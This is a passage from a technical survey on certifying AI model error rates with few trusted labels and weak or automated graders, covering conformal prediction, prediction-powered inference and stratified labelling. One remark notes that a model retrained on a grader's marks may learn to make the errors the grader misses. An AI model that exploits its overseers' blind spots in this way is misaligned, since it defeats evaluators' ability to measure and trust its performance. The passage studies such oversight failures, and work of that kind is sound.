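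The number of trusted labels needed per group grows slowly, roughly with the logarithm of the number of groups, but the total grows quickly. A small margin increases the number needed even more. With 50 groups and a true risk of 9 percent instead of 5 percent, each group needs 13,407 labels.

Priye and colleagues measured the effect on four real tasks, with one model per task. The table shows the share of candidate cases that the model could answer with a certificate, first with a single certificate for all cases and then with one per group.

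| Task | Groups | 20% target, together | 20% target, separate | 10% target, together | 10% target, separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calling software tools | 4 | 79% | 41% | 17% | 9% |
| Blocking toxic comments | 5 | 100% | 91% | 97% | 85% |
| Classifying skin lesions | 7 | 100% | 72% | 52% | 46% |
| Recommending films | 18 | 65% | 47% | 32% | 4% |

Using a few groups can be better than using one because each group has its own threshold, so a hard group no longer makes the threshold stricter for an easy one. For film recommendations with a 20 percent target, the share rose from 65 percent with one group to 79 percent with two, and it fell below 65 percent only when the groups became too small.

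When some groups have too few labels, the user can merge them. In simulations by Priye and colleagues, merging groups with a planning method given the true error rates raised the certified share by about 16 percentage points over balancing group sizes. When the method estimated those rates, the gain was only 0.5 points. Using one part of the planning data to propose groupings and another to choose between them raised the gain to 6 points, though on a different set of simulated cases. The user must settle the grouping before looking at the certification labels, so planning needs separate labels.

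Merging also weakens the guarantee for hard groups, where it matters most under weak supervision. If a hard group is merged with an easy one, the certificate covers only their average. Priye and colleagues tested a rule that forbids merging across topics, using a set of user requests with 18 topics. The rule reduced the certified share by 17 to 25 percentage points, and even the better methods certified some part of fewer than six topics on average.

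A safer way to gain certificates is to divide δ unevenly. The overall guarantee holds for any division the user fixes in advance, as long as the parts add up to no more than δ. Giving more to groups that are close to passing raised the certified share by an average of 3.8 points with known error rates and 1.1 points with estimated ones. The groups don't change, so a certificate for the hard region still covers only that region.

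### Prediction sets from small samples

Conformal prediction can work with very few trusted labels, because its guarantee holds only on average over calibration sets. Nine labels are enough for a 90 percent target, with the largest of the nine scores as the threshold. With fewer than nine, the predictor has to return every possible label.

The coverage that a user gets from one small calibration set can be far from the average. Without tied scores, it follows the Beta distribution given earlier, and Angelopoulos and colleagues give a simple approximation to its spread:

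$$\text{standard deviation} \approx \sqrt{\frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)}{n+2}}.$$

At a 90 percent target, the standard deviation of coverage across calibration sets is about 3 percentage points with 100 labels and 1 point with 1,000. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) explains that the lower tail of the coverage distribution shows how often a calibration set leads to poor coverage. With 100 labels, coverage is below 85 percent in about 5.5 percent of calibration sets.

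A user who wants a certificate for their own prediction sets can choose a higher threshold. If the threshold is the k-th smallest of n scores, coverage is below 1 − α with probability

$$\sum_{j=0}^{n-k}\binom{n}{j}\alpha^{j}(1-\alpha)^{n-j}.$$

This is the binomial calculation from selective prediction, except that it counts calibration examples above the threshold instead of errors. The minimum is therefore the same. Guaranteeing 90 percent coverage with 95 percent confidence takes at least 29 labels, and with exactly 29 the threshold must be the largest calibration score.

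With 100 labels, the user takes the 96th smallest score instead of the 91st. Average coverage is k/(n + 1), as *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) derives, so it rises from 90.1 to 95.0 percent. With 1,000 labels, the user takes the 916th score instead of the 901st, and average coverage rises only to 91.5 percent. A small sample leads to larger prediction sets because the user needs a larger margin against an unlucky sample.

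### Repeated attempts at the same task

All these numbers are for independent examples. In evaluations of AI agents, the examples often aren't independent, because several agents attempt the same task or one agent attempts it many times. If a task is easy, most attempts at it succeed, so an extra attempt provides less information than an attempt at a new task.

Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect. For m attempts per task and a correlation ρ between the outcomes of two attempts at the same task, it is

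$$1 + (m-1)\rho.$$

Dividing the number of labels by the design effect gives the approximate number of independent labels they are worth. Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation*, studied 512 attempts at 32 simple web tasks, with 16 per task and a correlation of 0.80. The design effect is 13, so the 512 labels are worth about 39 independent ones.

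Gan and colleagues wanted to know how many attempts a small language model could judge without a person reading them. The model automatically rejects attempts it rates as very unlikely to have succeeded, and the error rate is the share of rejected attempts that had succeeded. With 40 thresholds and a maximum error rate of 20 percent, the usual binomial certificate allowed the model to reject 98 percent of attempts.

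To check the certificate, Gan and colleagues drew 32 tasks at random with replacement, kept all the attempts at each drawn task, and recalculated the error rate. Over 3,000 repetitions, the error rate exceeded the budget 17.5 percent of the time, instead of the promised maximum of 5 percent. With a 10 percent budget, the figure was 6.9 percent. In the other collections, where correlations were mostly lower or the judge had a larger margin, it was at most 3.2 percent.

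This check doesn't show that the true error rate was above 20 percent. Only 16 percent of the attempts had succeeded, so even rejecting all of them unread would have met the budget in this sample. If the true error rate were about 15 percent, the rate measured on the equivalent of 39 independent attempts would exceed 20 percent by chance about as often as Gan and colleagues observed. The certificate is still flawed, because there was too little evidence to support its 95 percent confidence level. In simulations where Gan and colleagues knew the true error rate, the usual certificate was false in at most 0.3 percent of trials. They attribute this low rate to the slack in the Bonferroni correction.

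Their alternative builds the resampling into the certificate.

1. Fix 40 candidate thresholds at evenly spaced quantiles of the judge's scores.
2. Draw as many tasks as the calibration set contains, with replacement, and keep all the attempts at each drawn task.
3. For each threshold, calculate the error rate among the attempts that the judge would decide automatically. Repeat the draw many times.
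4. Certify a threshold if the 1 − δ/40 quantile of its error rates is within the budget. With δ = 0.05, this is the 99.875th percentile.
5. Among the certified thresholds, use the one that decides the most attempts.

This is a bootstrap, a method that estimates how much a result would vary by resampling the sample as if it were the population. Its guarantee is asymptotic, meaning that it holds in the limit as the number of tasks grows but has not been proven for any particular finite number. In Gan and colleagues' simulations with 20 to 500 tasks, at most 1 percent of the certificates were false. On real collections, every threshold they set on one group of tasks also stayed within its budget on another.

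The bootstrap has a weakness when errors are rare. If the calibration set contains no errors below some threshold, every resample has an error rate of zero, and the threshold passes however small the sample is. On 21 attempts at seven code-repair tasks, the method certified 13 attempts (62 percent). An exact bound would need at least 29 independent error-free attempts for the same 10 percent budget. Gan and colleagues disregard this result because seven tasks is fewer than the 20 they tested in simulation.

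Methods with exact guarantees exist but need many tasks. The simplest keeps one random attempt per task, which makes the examples independent if the tasks are. Balaji did this with repeated answers to the same maths problem. With a 10 percent error budget and 40 thresholds, this method needs at least 64 tasks decided automatically without any errors, and it certified nothing on any of Gan and colleagues' seven collections. Testing thresholds in a fixed order would reduce the minimum to 29, which is still a lot for a collection of 32 tasks.

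For clustered data, prediction sets can rely on a weaker assumption than ordinary exchangeability. *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (2026) describes hierarchical exchangeability, under which whole groups can be reordered, and so can the examples within each group. Attempts at the same task may then be strongly correlated, provided the new task resembles the calibration tasks. Labelling more tasks is usually a better use of the budget than labelling more attempts at each one.

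### Answers chosen after calibration

A random sample of trusted labels protects the user only if the deployed model faces the same kinds of questions as in the sample and produces its answers in the same way. Balaji applied thresholds set on the maths problems to the same models' answers on other benchmarks. The error rate among accepted answers exceeded the target in 40 of the 45 combinations where the new task's error rate was above the target, and in none of the 27 where the new task was easier. The accepted answers were typically almost as error-prone as the full set. A later section covers trusted samples that leave out the hardest cases.

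Best-of-n selection, a common way to improve a language model's output, can change the answers even when the questions stay the same. The model writes n answers, and the user keeps the one with the highest score. This tends to select wrong answers that the score overrates, including some that would rarely appear if the model wrote only one answer.

Balaji tested this on two models, with thresholds set on single answers. In calibration draws that produced a certificate, going from one answer to the best of 32 raised the error rate among accepted answers for three combinations of model and score: from 0.87 to 1.52 times the target, from 0.78 to 1.12, and from 0.92 to 1.25. For a fourth, the error rate stayed at about 0.7 times the target because the score was good enough for selection to improve the answers.

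The error rate exceeded the target in at most 5.6 percent of all draws, below the 10 percent that δ allows. That share was low because most draws produced no certificate, so it doesn't show the problem with the certificates that the procedure did issue.

Calibrating on answers that went through the same selection makes the guarantee valid again, but certificates become even rarer. When selection kept the best of 32 answers, the average acceptance rate fell to 0.5 percent or less for three of the four combinations. For the fourth, it rose from 9 to 22 percent because selection reduced that model's overall error rate from about 20 to 12 percent, below the 16 percent target.

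## Combining a few trusted labels with many weak ones

The chemistry company has a grader that can mark any number of answers and a chemist who can mark a few hundred. A certificate based only on the grader's marks bounds the wrong quantity, and one based only on the chemist's marks ignores the grader. Several methods combine the two, using the trusted labels to measure how far off the weak ones are and the weak labels to make the estimate more precise. These methods can work very well when the supervisor is more accurate than the model. With a weak supervisor, they save far fewer trusted labels, and some do worse than using the trusted labels alone.

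### Estimating the gap from trusted labels

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced prediction-powered inference in 2023 as a general way of combining a few true measurements with many predicted ones. To apply it to selective risk, let ℓ be 1 if the model's answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. Let ℓ̃ be 1 if the answer disagrees with the weak label and 0 if it agrees. The user has weak labels for N answered inputs. For a separate random sample of n answered inputs, the user has both a trusted label and a weak one. The estimated risk is

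$$\hat R = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \tilde\ell_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(\ell_i - \tilde\ell_i\big).$$

Suppose the grader marks 2 percent of 10,000 answers wrong. The chemist marks 14 of another 200 answers wrong, while the grader marks 4 of the same 200 wrong. The difference is 10 in 200, or 5 percentage points, so the estimated risk is 2 + 5 = 7 percent.

The estimate is unbiased however bad the supervisor is. The expected value of ℓ̃ is the same in both samples, so it cancels and leaves the expected value of ℓ, which is the selective risk. The second sum estimates S − U, the selective risk minus the proxy risk. Each shared error in the trusted sample raises the estimate by 1/n, and each unrewarded correction lowers it by 1/n.

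The cancellation requires that the trusted sample be drawn at random from the same population as the weakly labelled inputs, and that the same supervisor label both samples in the same way.

### When weak labels make the estimate worse

An unbiased estimate can still be imprecise. The variance of this one is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\tilde\ell)}{N} + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\ell-\tilde\ell)}{n}.$$

With unlimited weak labels, the first term disappears, leaving only the correction. If the task has two labels, ℓ and ℓ̃ differ exactly when the supervisor is wrong, so the variance per trusted label is ε − (S − U)², where ε is the supervisor's error rate on the answered inputs. With trusted labels alone, the variance per label is R(1 − R). When these rates are small, the squares matter little and the two variances are roughly ε and R. Adding weak labels therefore tends to help if the supervisor is more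 accurate than the model and to hurt if it is less accurate.

The remedy is to give the weak labels less weight. In the version called PPI++, the user multiplies everything that comes from weak labels by a number λ:

$$\hat R_\lambda = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell_i + \lambda\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\tilde\ell_j - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\tilde\ell_i\right).$$

Setting λ to 1 gives the original method, and setting it to 0 ignores the weak labels. The term in brackets has an expected value of zero, so the estimate is unbiased for any λ fixed in advance. With unlimited weak labels, the best choice is λ = Cov(ℓ, ℓ̃)/Var(ℓ̃), which reduces the variance per trusted label to

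$$R(1-R)(1-\rho^2),$$

where ρ is the correlation between the model's true errors and its disagreements with the supervisor.

The table shows the results of these formulas for the two-region example, where both models answer every input and the supervisor is wrong on 8.8 percent of inputs.

| | Variance, trusted labels only | Variance, λ = 1 | Best λ | Variance, best λ | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
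| Imitator | 0.0769 | 0.0839 | 0.32 | 0.0749 | 2.6% |
| Corrector | 0.0177 | 0.0828 | 0.10 | 0.0168 | 4.9% |

If the weak labels get full weight, the user needs 4.7 times as many trusted labels to measure the corrector's risk as precisely as without any weak labels. This is because the corrector is rarely wrong, so the chemist's marks vary little, but it often disagrees with the supervisor, so the correction varies a lot. At the best weight, an unlimited supply of weak labels can replace about 10 of the 208 trusted labels that gave the corrector a good chance of a certificate.

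### The factor-of-two limit

The saving is small in other cases too. In *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (2024), Dorner, Nastl and Hardt prove that when a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no method of correcting its marks can more than halve the number of trusted labels needed. They found even smaller savings in practice.

The limit follows from the formula above if three conditions hold: the marks are simply right or wrong, the supervisor errs at least as often as the model (ε ≥ R), and it is more likely to mark an answer wrong when the answer is wrong. The last condition excludes a supervisor that is nearly always mistaken, whose marks the user could simply reverse. The correlation is then highest when the model and the supervisor share no errors. The supervisor flags all the model's mistakes, plus a share ε of answers that were right, and

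$$\rho^2 = \frac{R\,(1-R-\varepsilon)}{(1-R)(R+\varepsilon)}.$$

This fractional reduction in variance falls as ε rises. At the smallest value allowed, ε = R, it equals (1 − 2R)/(2 − 2R), which is always below one half. Doubling the number of trusted labels would halve the variance, so the weak labels help less than a second trusted sample of the same size as the first.

With R at 1.8 percent and ε at 8.8 percent, the variance reduction for the corrector could be at most 15 percent. It is only 4.9 percent because the corrector shares some of the supervisor's errors. The imitator's error rate is close to the supervisor's, so its reduction could be as high as 44 percent, but it shares so many of the supervisor's errors that the actual reduction is close to zero. By contrast, a supervisor that errs on 1 percent of inputs and shares no errors with a model that errs on 5 percent would reduce the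 variance by 82 percent.

Weighting is the best use of a single right-or-wrong mark in large samples, because the mark has only two values and a straight line can describe any relation between it and the true error rate. To do better, the user needs a more informative signal, such as the votes of several judges.

Li (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, studied how to turn such votes into probabilities when some trusted labels are available. On four benchmarks where judges choose the better of two responses, keeping all the judges and calibrating the combined result usually gave better probabilities than the common practice of keeping only the most accurate ones. On RewardBench 2, for example, the average log loss was 0.006 with all 174 judges and 0.013 with the best five. A judge that is right 30 percent of the time can be as useful as one that is right 70 percent of the time, because calibration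 can reverse its votes.

A panel's calibrated probability could replace ℓ̃ in the estimate, provided the user fits it on trusted labels that the correction doesn't use. But Li's benchmarks differ greatly from weak supervision. A log loss of 0.006 means that the panel typically gave the right answer a probability above 99 percent, and about 930 pairs with known answers were available for calibration. Li's theoretical results also assume that judges err independently given the true answer, but the errors of separately built language models are often correlated.

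### Setting a threshold with both kinds of label

A risk estimate alone does not provide a guarantee, so *Semi-Supervised Risk Control via Prediction-Powered Inference* (Einbinder, Ringel and Romano, 2024) turns the estimate into an upper confidence bound and uses the bound to choose a threshold. The search tests settings in a fixed order, as in Learn then Test, so it also works for selective risk.

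Their general method pairs each trusted example with a block of weakly labelled ones. With 200 trusted and 10,000 weak examples, each block has 50. For each pair, the user computes

$$W_i = \big(\text{average of } \tilde\ell \text{ in block } i\big) + \ell_i - \tilde\ell_i.$$

The W's are independent and their average is the unweighted estimate R̂, so any method that bounds the mean of independent bounded numbers gives a valid bound on the risk. The paper's preferred method gives a bound that holds at every sample size. A bound based on the normal distribution is tighter but holds only in the limit of large samples.

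The exact bound needs a wide margin in small samples because each W can be anywhere from −1 to 2, instead of just 0 or 1. The user also loses the exact guarantee by choosing λ from the calibration data, so Einbinder and colleagues leave λ at 1. That is a poor default under weak supervision, as the corrector shows. They point out that the user could tune λ on a separate set of trusted labels, but labels used for tuning are no longer available for the certificate.

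For losses that are either 0 or 1, they offer another method that works better with few trusted labels. It drops the negative part of the correction:

$$R \le \tilde R + P(\ell = 1,\ \tilde\ell = 0) = \tilde R + S.$$

The user applies the exact binomial bound to R̃ and S separately, using a small part of δ for R̃ and the rest for S, and adds the two bounds. In terms of the five cases, the method adds the shared errors that R̃ misses but does not subtract the unrewarded corrections that R̃ counts as errors. The sum R̃ + S therefore equals R + U, which overstates the true risk R by U, the rate of unrewarded corrections.

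For the imitator, the sum is 9.6 percent, close to its true risk of 8.4 percent, and the method correctly prevents it from answering every input at a 5 percent target. For the corrector, the sum is 9.8 percent, more than five times its true risk. More labels of either kind don't help, because the bound converges to this sum. If the corrector is more confident on every easy input than on any hard one, and its confidence doesn't distinguish between hard inputs, the method lets it answer at most about 87 percent of all inputs, whereas with enough trusted labels and no weak ones it could answer all of them.

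Einbinder and colleagues tested their methods on ImageNet with a target miss rate of 15 percent and δ = 0.1, over 100 random splits of the data.

- With 130 trusted labels, the normal approximation missed the target in 18 percent of the splits instead of at most 10 percent.
- The general method with an exact bound was valid throughout but overcautious at small sample sizes. It tended to do better than trusted labels alone as the sample grew.
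- The method for 0-or-1 losses did best with few trusted labels.
- Treating the predicted labels as true, with no correction, gave invalid coverage.

A test on film reviews gave similar results. A language model read each review from the start and stopped once it was confident enough, and the methods limited how much accuracy this lost. With 300 trusted labels and 50,000 unlabelled reviews, the general method with the exact bound never let the model stop early, while the method for 0-or-1 losses mostly let it stop earlier than trusted labels alone did. With 4,000 trusted labels, the general method did better than trusted labels alone, but the method for 0-or-1 losses no longer did.

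Both experiments labelled the unlabelled data with the top predictions of the model under test, not with a weak supervisor. On ImageNet, the model's top prediction never has a higher nonconformity score than the true label, so U is zero and dropping the negative part of the correction loses nothing. This is the most favourable case for the method, and the least favourable is a model that corrects its supervisor.

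### Converting the target

Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, leave the proxy risk as it is and change the target. Their test describes the grader by two rates. The true positive rate (TPR) is the probability that it marks a wrong answer wrong, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the probability that it marks a right answer wrong. The proxy risk is therefore

$$\tilde R = \mathrm{FPR} + (\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR})\,R.$$

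If TPR is larger than FPR, the selective risk is below the target r\* exactly when the proxy risk is below

$$r' = \mathrm{FPR} + (\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR})\,r^*.$$

The test has four steps.

1. Have the grader mark the trusted sample, and count how often it flags wrong answers and right answers. This gives estimates of TPR and FPR.
2. Use them to compute the converted target r′.
3. Subtract a margin for sampling error,

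$$z\,\sqrt{\frac{r'(1-r')}{N} + (r^*)^2\,\frac{\mathrm{TPR}(1-\mathrm{TPR})}{n_1} + (1-r^*)^2\,\frac{\mathrm{FPR}(1-\mathrm{FPR})}{n_0}}.$$

4. Certify the model if the grader flags a smaller share of the N answers than the result.

Here n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of wrong and right answers in the trusted sample, and z is the 1 − δ quantile of the standard normal distribution (1.645 for δ = 0.05). The last two terms under the root account for uncertainty in the grader's estimated rates. Without them, a small trusted sample would often produce false certificates.

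With the true rates, the test gets both models in the two-region example right. The target is 5 percent.

| | TPR | FPR | Converted target | Proxy risk | Certificate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitator | 9.5% | 1.3% | 1.7% | 2.0% | no |
| Corrector | 55.6% | 8.1% | 10.5% | 9.0% | yes |

This test measures the rates on the model's own answers, so unlike the confusion-matrix corrections, it doesn't require the imitator's errors to be independent of the supervisor's. The imitator's TPR is low because the supervisor catches fewer than one in ten of the imitator's mistakes.

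### In what sense the guarantee is finite-sample

Feng and colleagues describe their guarantee as finite-sample, meaning that it holds for any amount of data. Their theorem bounds the probability of certifying a model that misses the target by

$$\delta + O\big(N^{-1/2} + n_1^{-1/2} + n_0^{-1/2}\big).$$

The inequality holds at every sample size, but its extra term means that it doesn't guarantee a probability below δ at any of them. This term arises from using a normal quantile for counts that are not normally distributed, and the theorem gives no value for its constant. A model exactly at the 5 percent error target makes about 10 errors in 208 answers, and 1/√10 is about 0.3, so the bound on the probability could be well above the δ of 0.05. The guarantee is therefore only asymptotic, unlike the guarantee of the binomial certificate, which uses only trusted labels.

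The theorem's guarantee also holds only on average over trusted samples, because the proof treats the estimated TPR and FPR as random. An unlucky sample can make a false certificate very likely, even though the theorem's wording suggests that the guarantee holds for the particular sample the user has.

In one of Feng and colleagues' examples, a small language model misclassified 41 percent of comments in a hate-speech dataset, and the target was at most 30 percent. In a trusted sample of 25 comments, the judge flagged all 8 that the model had misclassified and 9 of the 17 it had classified correctly. At those rates, the 30 percent error target converts to a flag rate of 67 percent, and subtracting the margin gives a threshold of about 46 percent. The judge flagged 44.7 percent of the large sample, which is below the threshold, so the test wrongly certified the model. A direct test on the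 same 25 trusted labels did not certify it.

A simple check would have exposed the problem. The judge flagged a smaller share of all comments than its estimated FPR of 53 percent, which is impossible if the estimates are right. Solving for the model's error rate from these estimates gives −17 percent. The margin also left out uncertainty in the TPR, because an estimate of 100 percent makes that term zero however few wrong answers the estimate is based on. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the approximation may be poor for very small samples or rare failures, and suggest exact binomial bounds as a future improvement.

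### Why the test needs a good judge

In simulations and on three real datasets, Feng and colleagues compared their converted-target test with a direct test on the trusted labels and several versions of prediction-powered inference. All of them kept the rate of false certificates near or below 5 percent, but they differed in how often they failed to certify a model that met the target. The converted-target test did better than the direct test when the judge had a high TPR and a low FPR, and worse otherwise. Prediction-powered inference usually did better than the converted-target test, especially with poor judges.

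The converted-target test uses the trusted sample only to estimate how the grader treats right and wrong answers. It does not use the number of trusted answers that were wrong, which is the most direct evidence about the model. When a model's true risk is close to the target, the test's variance is 1/ρ² times that of prediction-powered inference with the best weight. For the corrector, 1/ρ² is about 20.

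Feng and colleagues also derive the condition under which their test has more power than the direct one when both samples are large:

$$(\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR})^2 > \frac{1}{R(1-R)}\left[(r^*)^2\,\frac{\mathrm{TPR}(1-\mathrm{TPR})}{R} + (1-r^*)^2\,\frac{\mathrm{FPR}(1-\mathrm{FPR})}{1-R}\right].$$

When R is close to r\*, this condition reduces to ρ² > ½. The factor-of-two limit rules this out for a supervisor no more accurate than the model, so near the target a weak supervisor can't make this test better than ignoring the weak labels. When the model is well below the target, a weak supervisor can satisfy the condition, but only if it misses very few of the model's errors. The corrector's supervisor misses 44 percent of them, which makes the left-hand side 0.22 and the right-hand side 5.8. According to Feng and colleagues' formula, the corrector would pass this test about 17 percent of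 the time with 208 trusted labels and unlimited weak ones, compared with 83 percent for the binomial certificate, which ignores the weak labels. It would need about 2,800 trusted labels to pass 80 percent of the time.

The judges in their experiments were at least as large as the models they judged. An 8-billion-parameter judge checked toxicity classifiers with 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, and judges with 8 and 70 billion checked the replies of a 7-billion-parameter chatbot. The good results with capable judges therefore provide little evidence about weak supervision.

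No practical method came close to an ideal version of the test that is given the grader's true rates. Feng and colleagues call the difference between the practical methods and the ideal version the oracle gap. With unlimited weak labels, the ideal version certifies every model below the target and no model above it. However, a user who knew both rates for a particular model could calculate its true risk from the equation for R̃, so the gap mostly reflects the extra information the ideal version is given.

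Partial knowledge of the rates can narrow the gap. When Feng and colleagues restricted the estimated rates to a range around the true values, the test certified more good models, especially with fewer than 50 trusted labels. But if the true rates lie outside the assumed range, the rate of false certificates can exceed δ. A range based on the supervisor's record on other models could easily be wrong.

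### The same model and the same answered inputs

A supervisor's TPR and FPR can depend on the model it grades, so rates measured on one model may not hold for another. In the two-region example, the same supervisor has a TPR of 55.6 percent for the corrector and 9.5 percent for the imitator. If the user measured the rates on the corrector and applied them to the imitator, the converted target would be 10.5 percent. The imitator's proxy risk is 2.0 percent, so it would pass easily even though its true risk is 8.4 percent.

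A new version of the same model raises the same problem. If the company retrains its model on the grader's marks, the new version may learn to make the mistakes that the grader misses. The TPR then falls, and using the old rates makes the new model look better than it is. The correction in prediction-powered inference is also specific to the model, because S − U depends on which of the supervisor's errors the model repeats.

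The rates also depend on which inputs the model answers. On easy inputs, the supervisor's TPR for the imitator is 50 percent and its FPR is 0.5 percent. If a user measured the rates on easy inputs and applied them to all inputs, the converted target would be 3.0 percent and the imitator would pass again. On hard inputs, the supervisor's TPR is 5.3 percent and its FPR is 6.5 percent, so it is slightly more likely to flag a right answer than a wrong one. The test requires TPR to be larger than FPR, so it would have to be reversed to work on hard inputs.

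Each threshold in a search needs its own TPR and FPR estimates, from the trusted examples that the model answers at that threshold. A strict threshold leaves few wrong answers for estimating the TPR. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) also builds TPR and FPR into its estimate, and offers an extension with separate rates for different regions of the outputs. Separate rates matter most when the trusted and weakly labelled samples contain these regions in different proportions. If both are random samples of the same answered inputs, the average rates are enough for a valid estimate.

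Changing the grader's instructions also changes the rates. On a set of toxic comments, Feng and colleagues compared two prompts with a rule that flagged a classification only when judges rejected it under both prompts. The combined rule had a higher TPR and a lower FPR than either prompt alone. A user who tries several prompts should choose among them using separate trusted data, because picking the one that looks best on the certification sample makes false certificates more likely.

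### Pseudo-labels with their own error bound

The methods so far compare weak and trusted labels on the same examples and adjust for the difference. *Selective Generation for Controllable Language Models* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2023) instead generates pseudo-labels for the unlabelled examples and bounds how often those labels are wrong.

A language model can phrase a right answer in many ways, so comparing its answer word for word with a reference answer marks many right answers wrong. Lee and colleagues therefore count an answer as right if it entails the reference answer, meaning that the reference must be true if the model's answer is. People have to judge entailment, which is expensive. The method gives a certificate for selective risk under this definition.

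A classifier trained to recognise entailment can estimate how likely an answer is to contradict the reference. Lee and colleagues use human-labelled examples to set the cutoff score for counting an answer as correct. They choose this cutoff with a form of conformal prediction whose guarantee holds with high probability over calibration sets. The cutoff limits the rate of mislabelling among the pseudo-labels, and the final certificate has to allow for both that rate and errors in the selection step.

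In the identity R = R̃ + S − U, R is the true error rate on selected answers, R̃ is the rate at which the pseudo-labels call those answers wrong, S is the rate at which they call wrong answers right, and U is the rate at which they call right answers wrong. Because U is never negative, R is at most R̃ + S, and bounding S is enough for safety. That bound comes from the trusted examples, so they still limit how tight the certificate can be.

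This setting is easier than weak supervision in one important way, because every example, including those without a human entailment judgement, comes with a reference answer that Lee and colleagues treat as true. The classifier only has to decide whether two statements agree, and it may do this well even on questions it could not answer itself. A weak supervisor on a new chemistry problem has no reference answer to compare with.

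Lee and colleagues also assume that whether an example gets a human label does not depend on its content or on whether the answer is right. Because the labels describe one model's answers, a new model needs new labels. In tests with both open and closed models on factual questions from the Natural Questions dataset, the semi-supervised method met its error targets and answered about as many questions as the baselines, or more.

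### Matching unlabelled examples to labelled ones

SemiCP is a method for conformal prediction with few trusted labels and no supervisor. It estimates the nonconformity score that each unlabelled example would have at its true label.

1. Take the model's top answer to the unlabelled example as a provisional label and compute its score.
2. Find the trusted example whose top answer has the closest score.
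3. On that trusted example, subtract the score of the top answer from the score of the true label.
4. Add this difference to the score from step 1, and include the result in the calibration set.

Suppose the top answer to an unlabelled question has a score of 0.44. The closest trusted example has a score of 0.45 for its top answer, which was wrong, and 0.70 for its true label. Adding the difference of 0.25 to 0.44 gives an estimated score of 0.69. If the trusted example's top answer had been right, the difference would have been zero and the estimate would have stayed at 0.44.

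The method assumes that examples with similar top-answer scores have similar differences between that score and the true label's score. Its coverage guarantee is asymptotic, so it needs a growing number of trusted examples to make the matches reliable. With 50 trusted and 5,000 unlabelled examples, the calibration set contains 5,050 scores but only 50 independent observations of how wrong the model can be, so the exact formulas for the spread of coverage don't hold with a sample size of 5,050.

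The unlabelled examples do show accurately how often the model is more or less confident. In the two-region example, suppose the model's confidence separates easy inputs from hard ones but carries no other information. A random trusted sample may contain too many or too few hard inputs by chance, and matching corrects this by giving hard inputs their true weight of 20 percent. For estimating the error rate of the model's top answers, this correction reduces the variance per trusted label by about 28 percent for the imitator and 1.4 percent for the corrector.

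For the imitator, knowing how many inputs are hard helps about ten times as much as having unlimited weak labels. The imitator is wrong far more often on hard inputs than on easy ones, so a trusted sample with too few hard inputs makes it look much safer than it is. The corrector's error rate differs less between hard and easy inputs, so the mix of inputs in the sample hardly matters for it.

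## Choosing which cases get trusted labels when the hard ones are hardest to judge

All the methods that use trusted labels need a random sample of the cases the model answers, and an expert who labels only the cases they can judge doesn't provide one. Suppose the chemist skips every question that looks difficult, and these are exactly the hard inputs of the two-region example. The imitator is wrong on 1 percent of easy inputs and 38 percent of hard ones, for a true risk of 8.4 percent. On 2,000 trusted labels, all for easy inputs, the imitator makes only about 20 errors. The binomial bound is then about 1.5 percent, and it approaches 1 percent as the chemist labels more easy questions. The imitator would also pass the 208-label test for a 5 percent target 98 percent of the time, although that test almost always rejects it on a random sample.

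### Overlap and inverse weighting

Every label in that sample is correct, but the sample violates a condition that statisticians call overlap: each case the guarantee covers must have some chance of getting a trusted label. The chances can differ between cases if the user knows them. Let πᵢ be the chance that case i gets a label, ξᵢ be 1 if it does and 0 if not, and ℓᵢ be 1 if the model's answer is wrong. With N answered inputs, the estimate

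$$\hat R = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\xi_i\,\ell_i}{\pi_i}$$

is unbiased, because ξᵢ/πᵢ has an expected value of 1 and each case therefore counts once on average.

Suppose the company has 10,000 answered questions, of which 2,000 are hard. The chemist labels each easy question with probability 1/40 and each hard one with probability 1/20, which gives about 200 easy labels and 100 hard ones. The imitator gets about 2 of the labeled easy questions wrong and 38 of the hard ones. Each easy error is weighted by 40 and each hard one by 20, so the estimated error rate is (80 + 760)/10,000, or 8.4 percent. Without the weights it would be 40/300, or 13.3 percent.

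If the hard questions have no chance of getting a trusted label, reweighting the sample can't help, because it contains no hard questions. The user can conclude only that the true risk lies between 0.8 percent (no hard answer is wrong) and 20.8 percent (every hard answer is wrong). By the two-worlds argument, weak labels can't narrow this range.

If each hard question has only a tiny chance of being labeled, the estimate can be unbiased but too noisy to be useful. Suppose the chemist labels each hard question with probability 1/1,000. There is a 47 percent chance that the sample contains none of the imitator's 760 errors on hard questions, in which case the estimate is close to 0.8 percent. Each such error that the sample does contain adds 10 percentage points.

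### Labelling more of the suspected hard cases

A user who suspects that certain inputs are hard can divide the inputs into groups, called strata, and decide how many labels each group gets. The estimated risk is the average of the groups' error rates, weighted by group size. It has the smallest variance when the number of labels in group g is proportional to

$$w_g\sqrt{R_g(1-R_g)},$$

where w_g is the group's share of the inputs and R_g its error rate. The table applies this to the two-region example and gives the variance per trusted label.

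| | Random sample | Labels in proportion to group size | Best split | Share of labels for hard inputs in the best split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitator | 0.0769 | 0.0550 | 0.0312 | 55% |
| Corrector | 0.0177 | 0.0174 | 0.0152 | 35% |

The best split of the trusted labels reduces the variance by 59 percent for the imitator and 14 percent for the corrector. An unlimited supply of weak labels reduced it by only 2.6 and 4.9 percent. The best split depends on error rates the user doesn't know in advance, but giving half the trusted labels to each group still reduces the variance by 59 and 7 percent.

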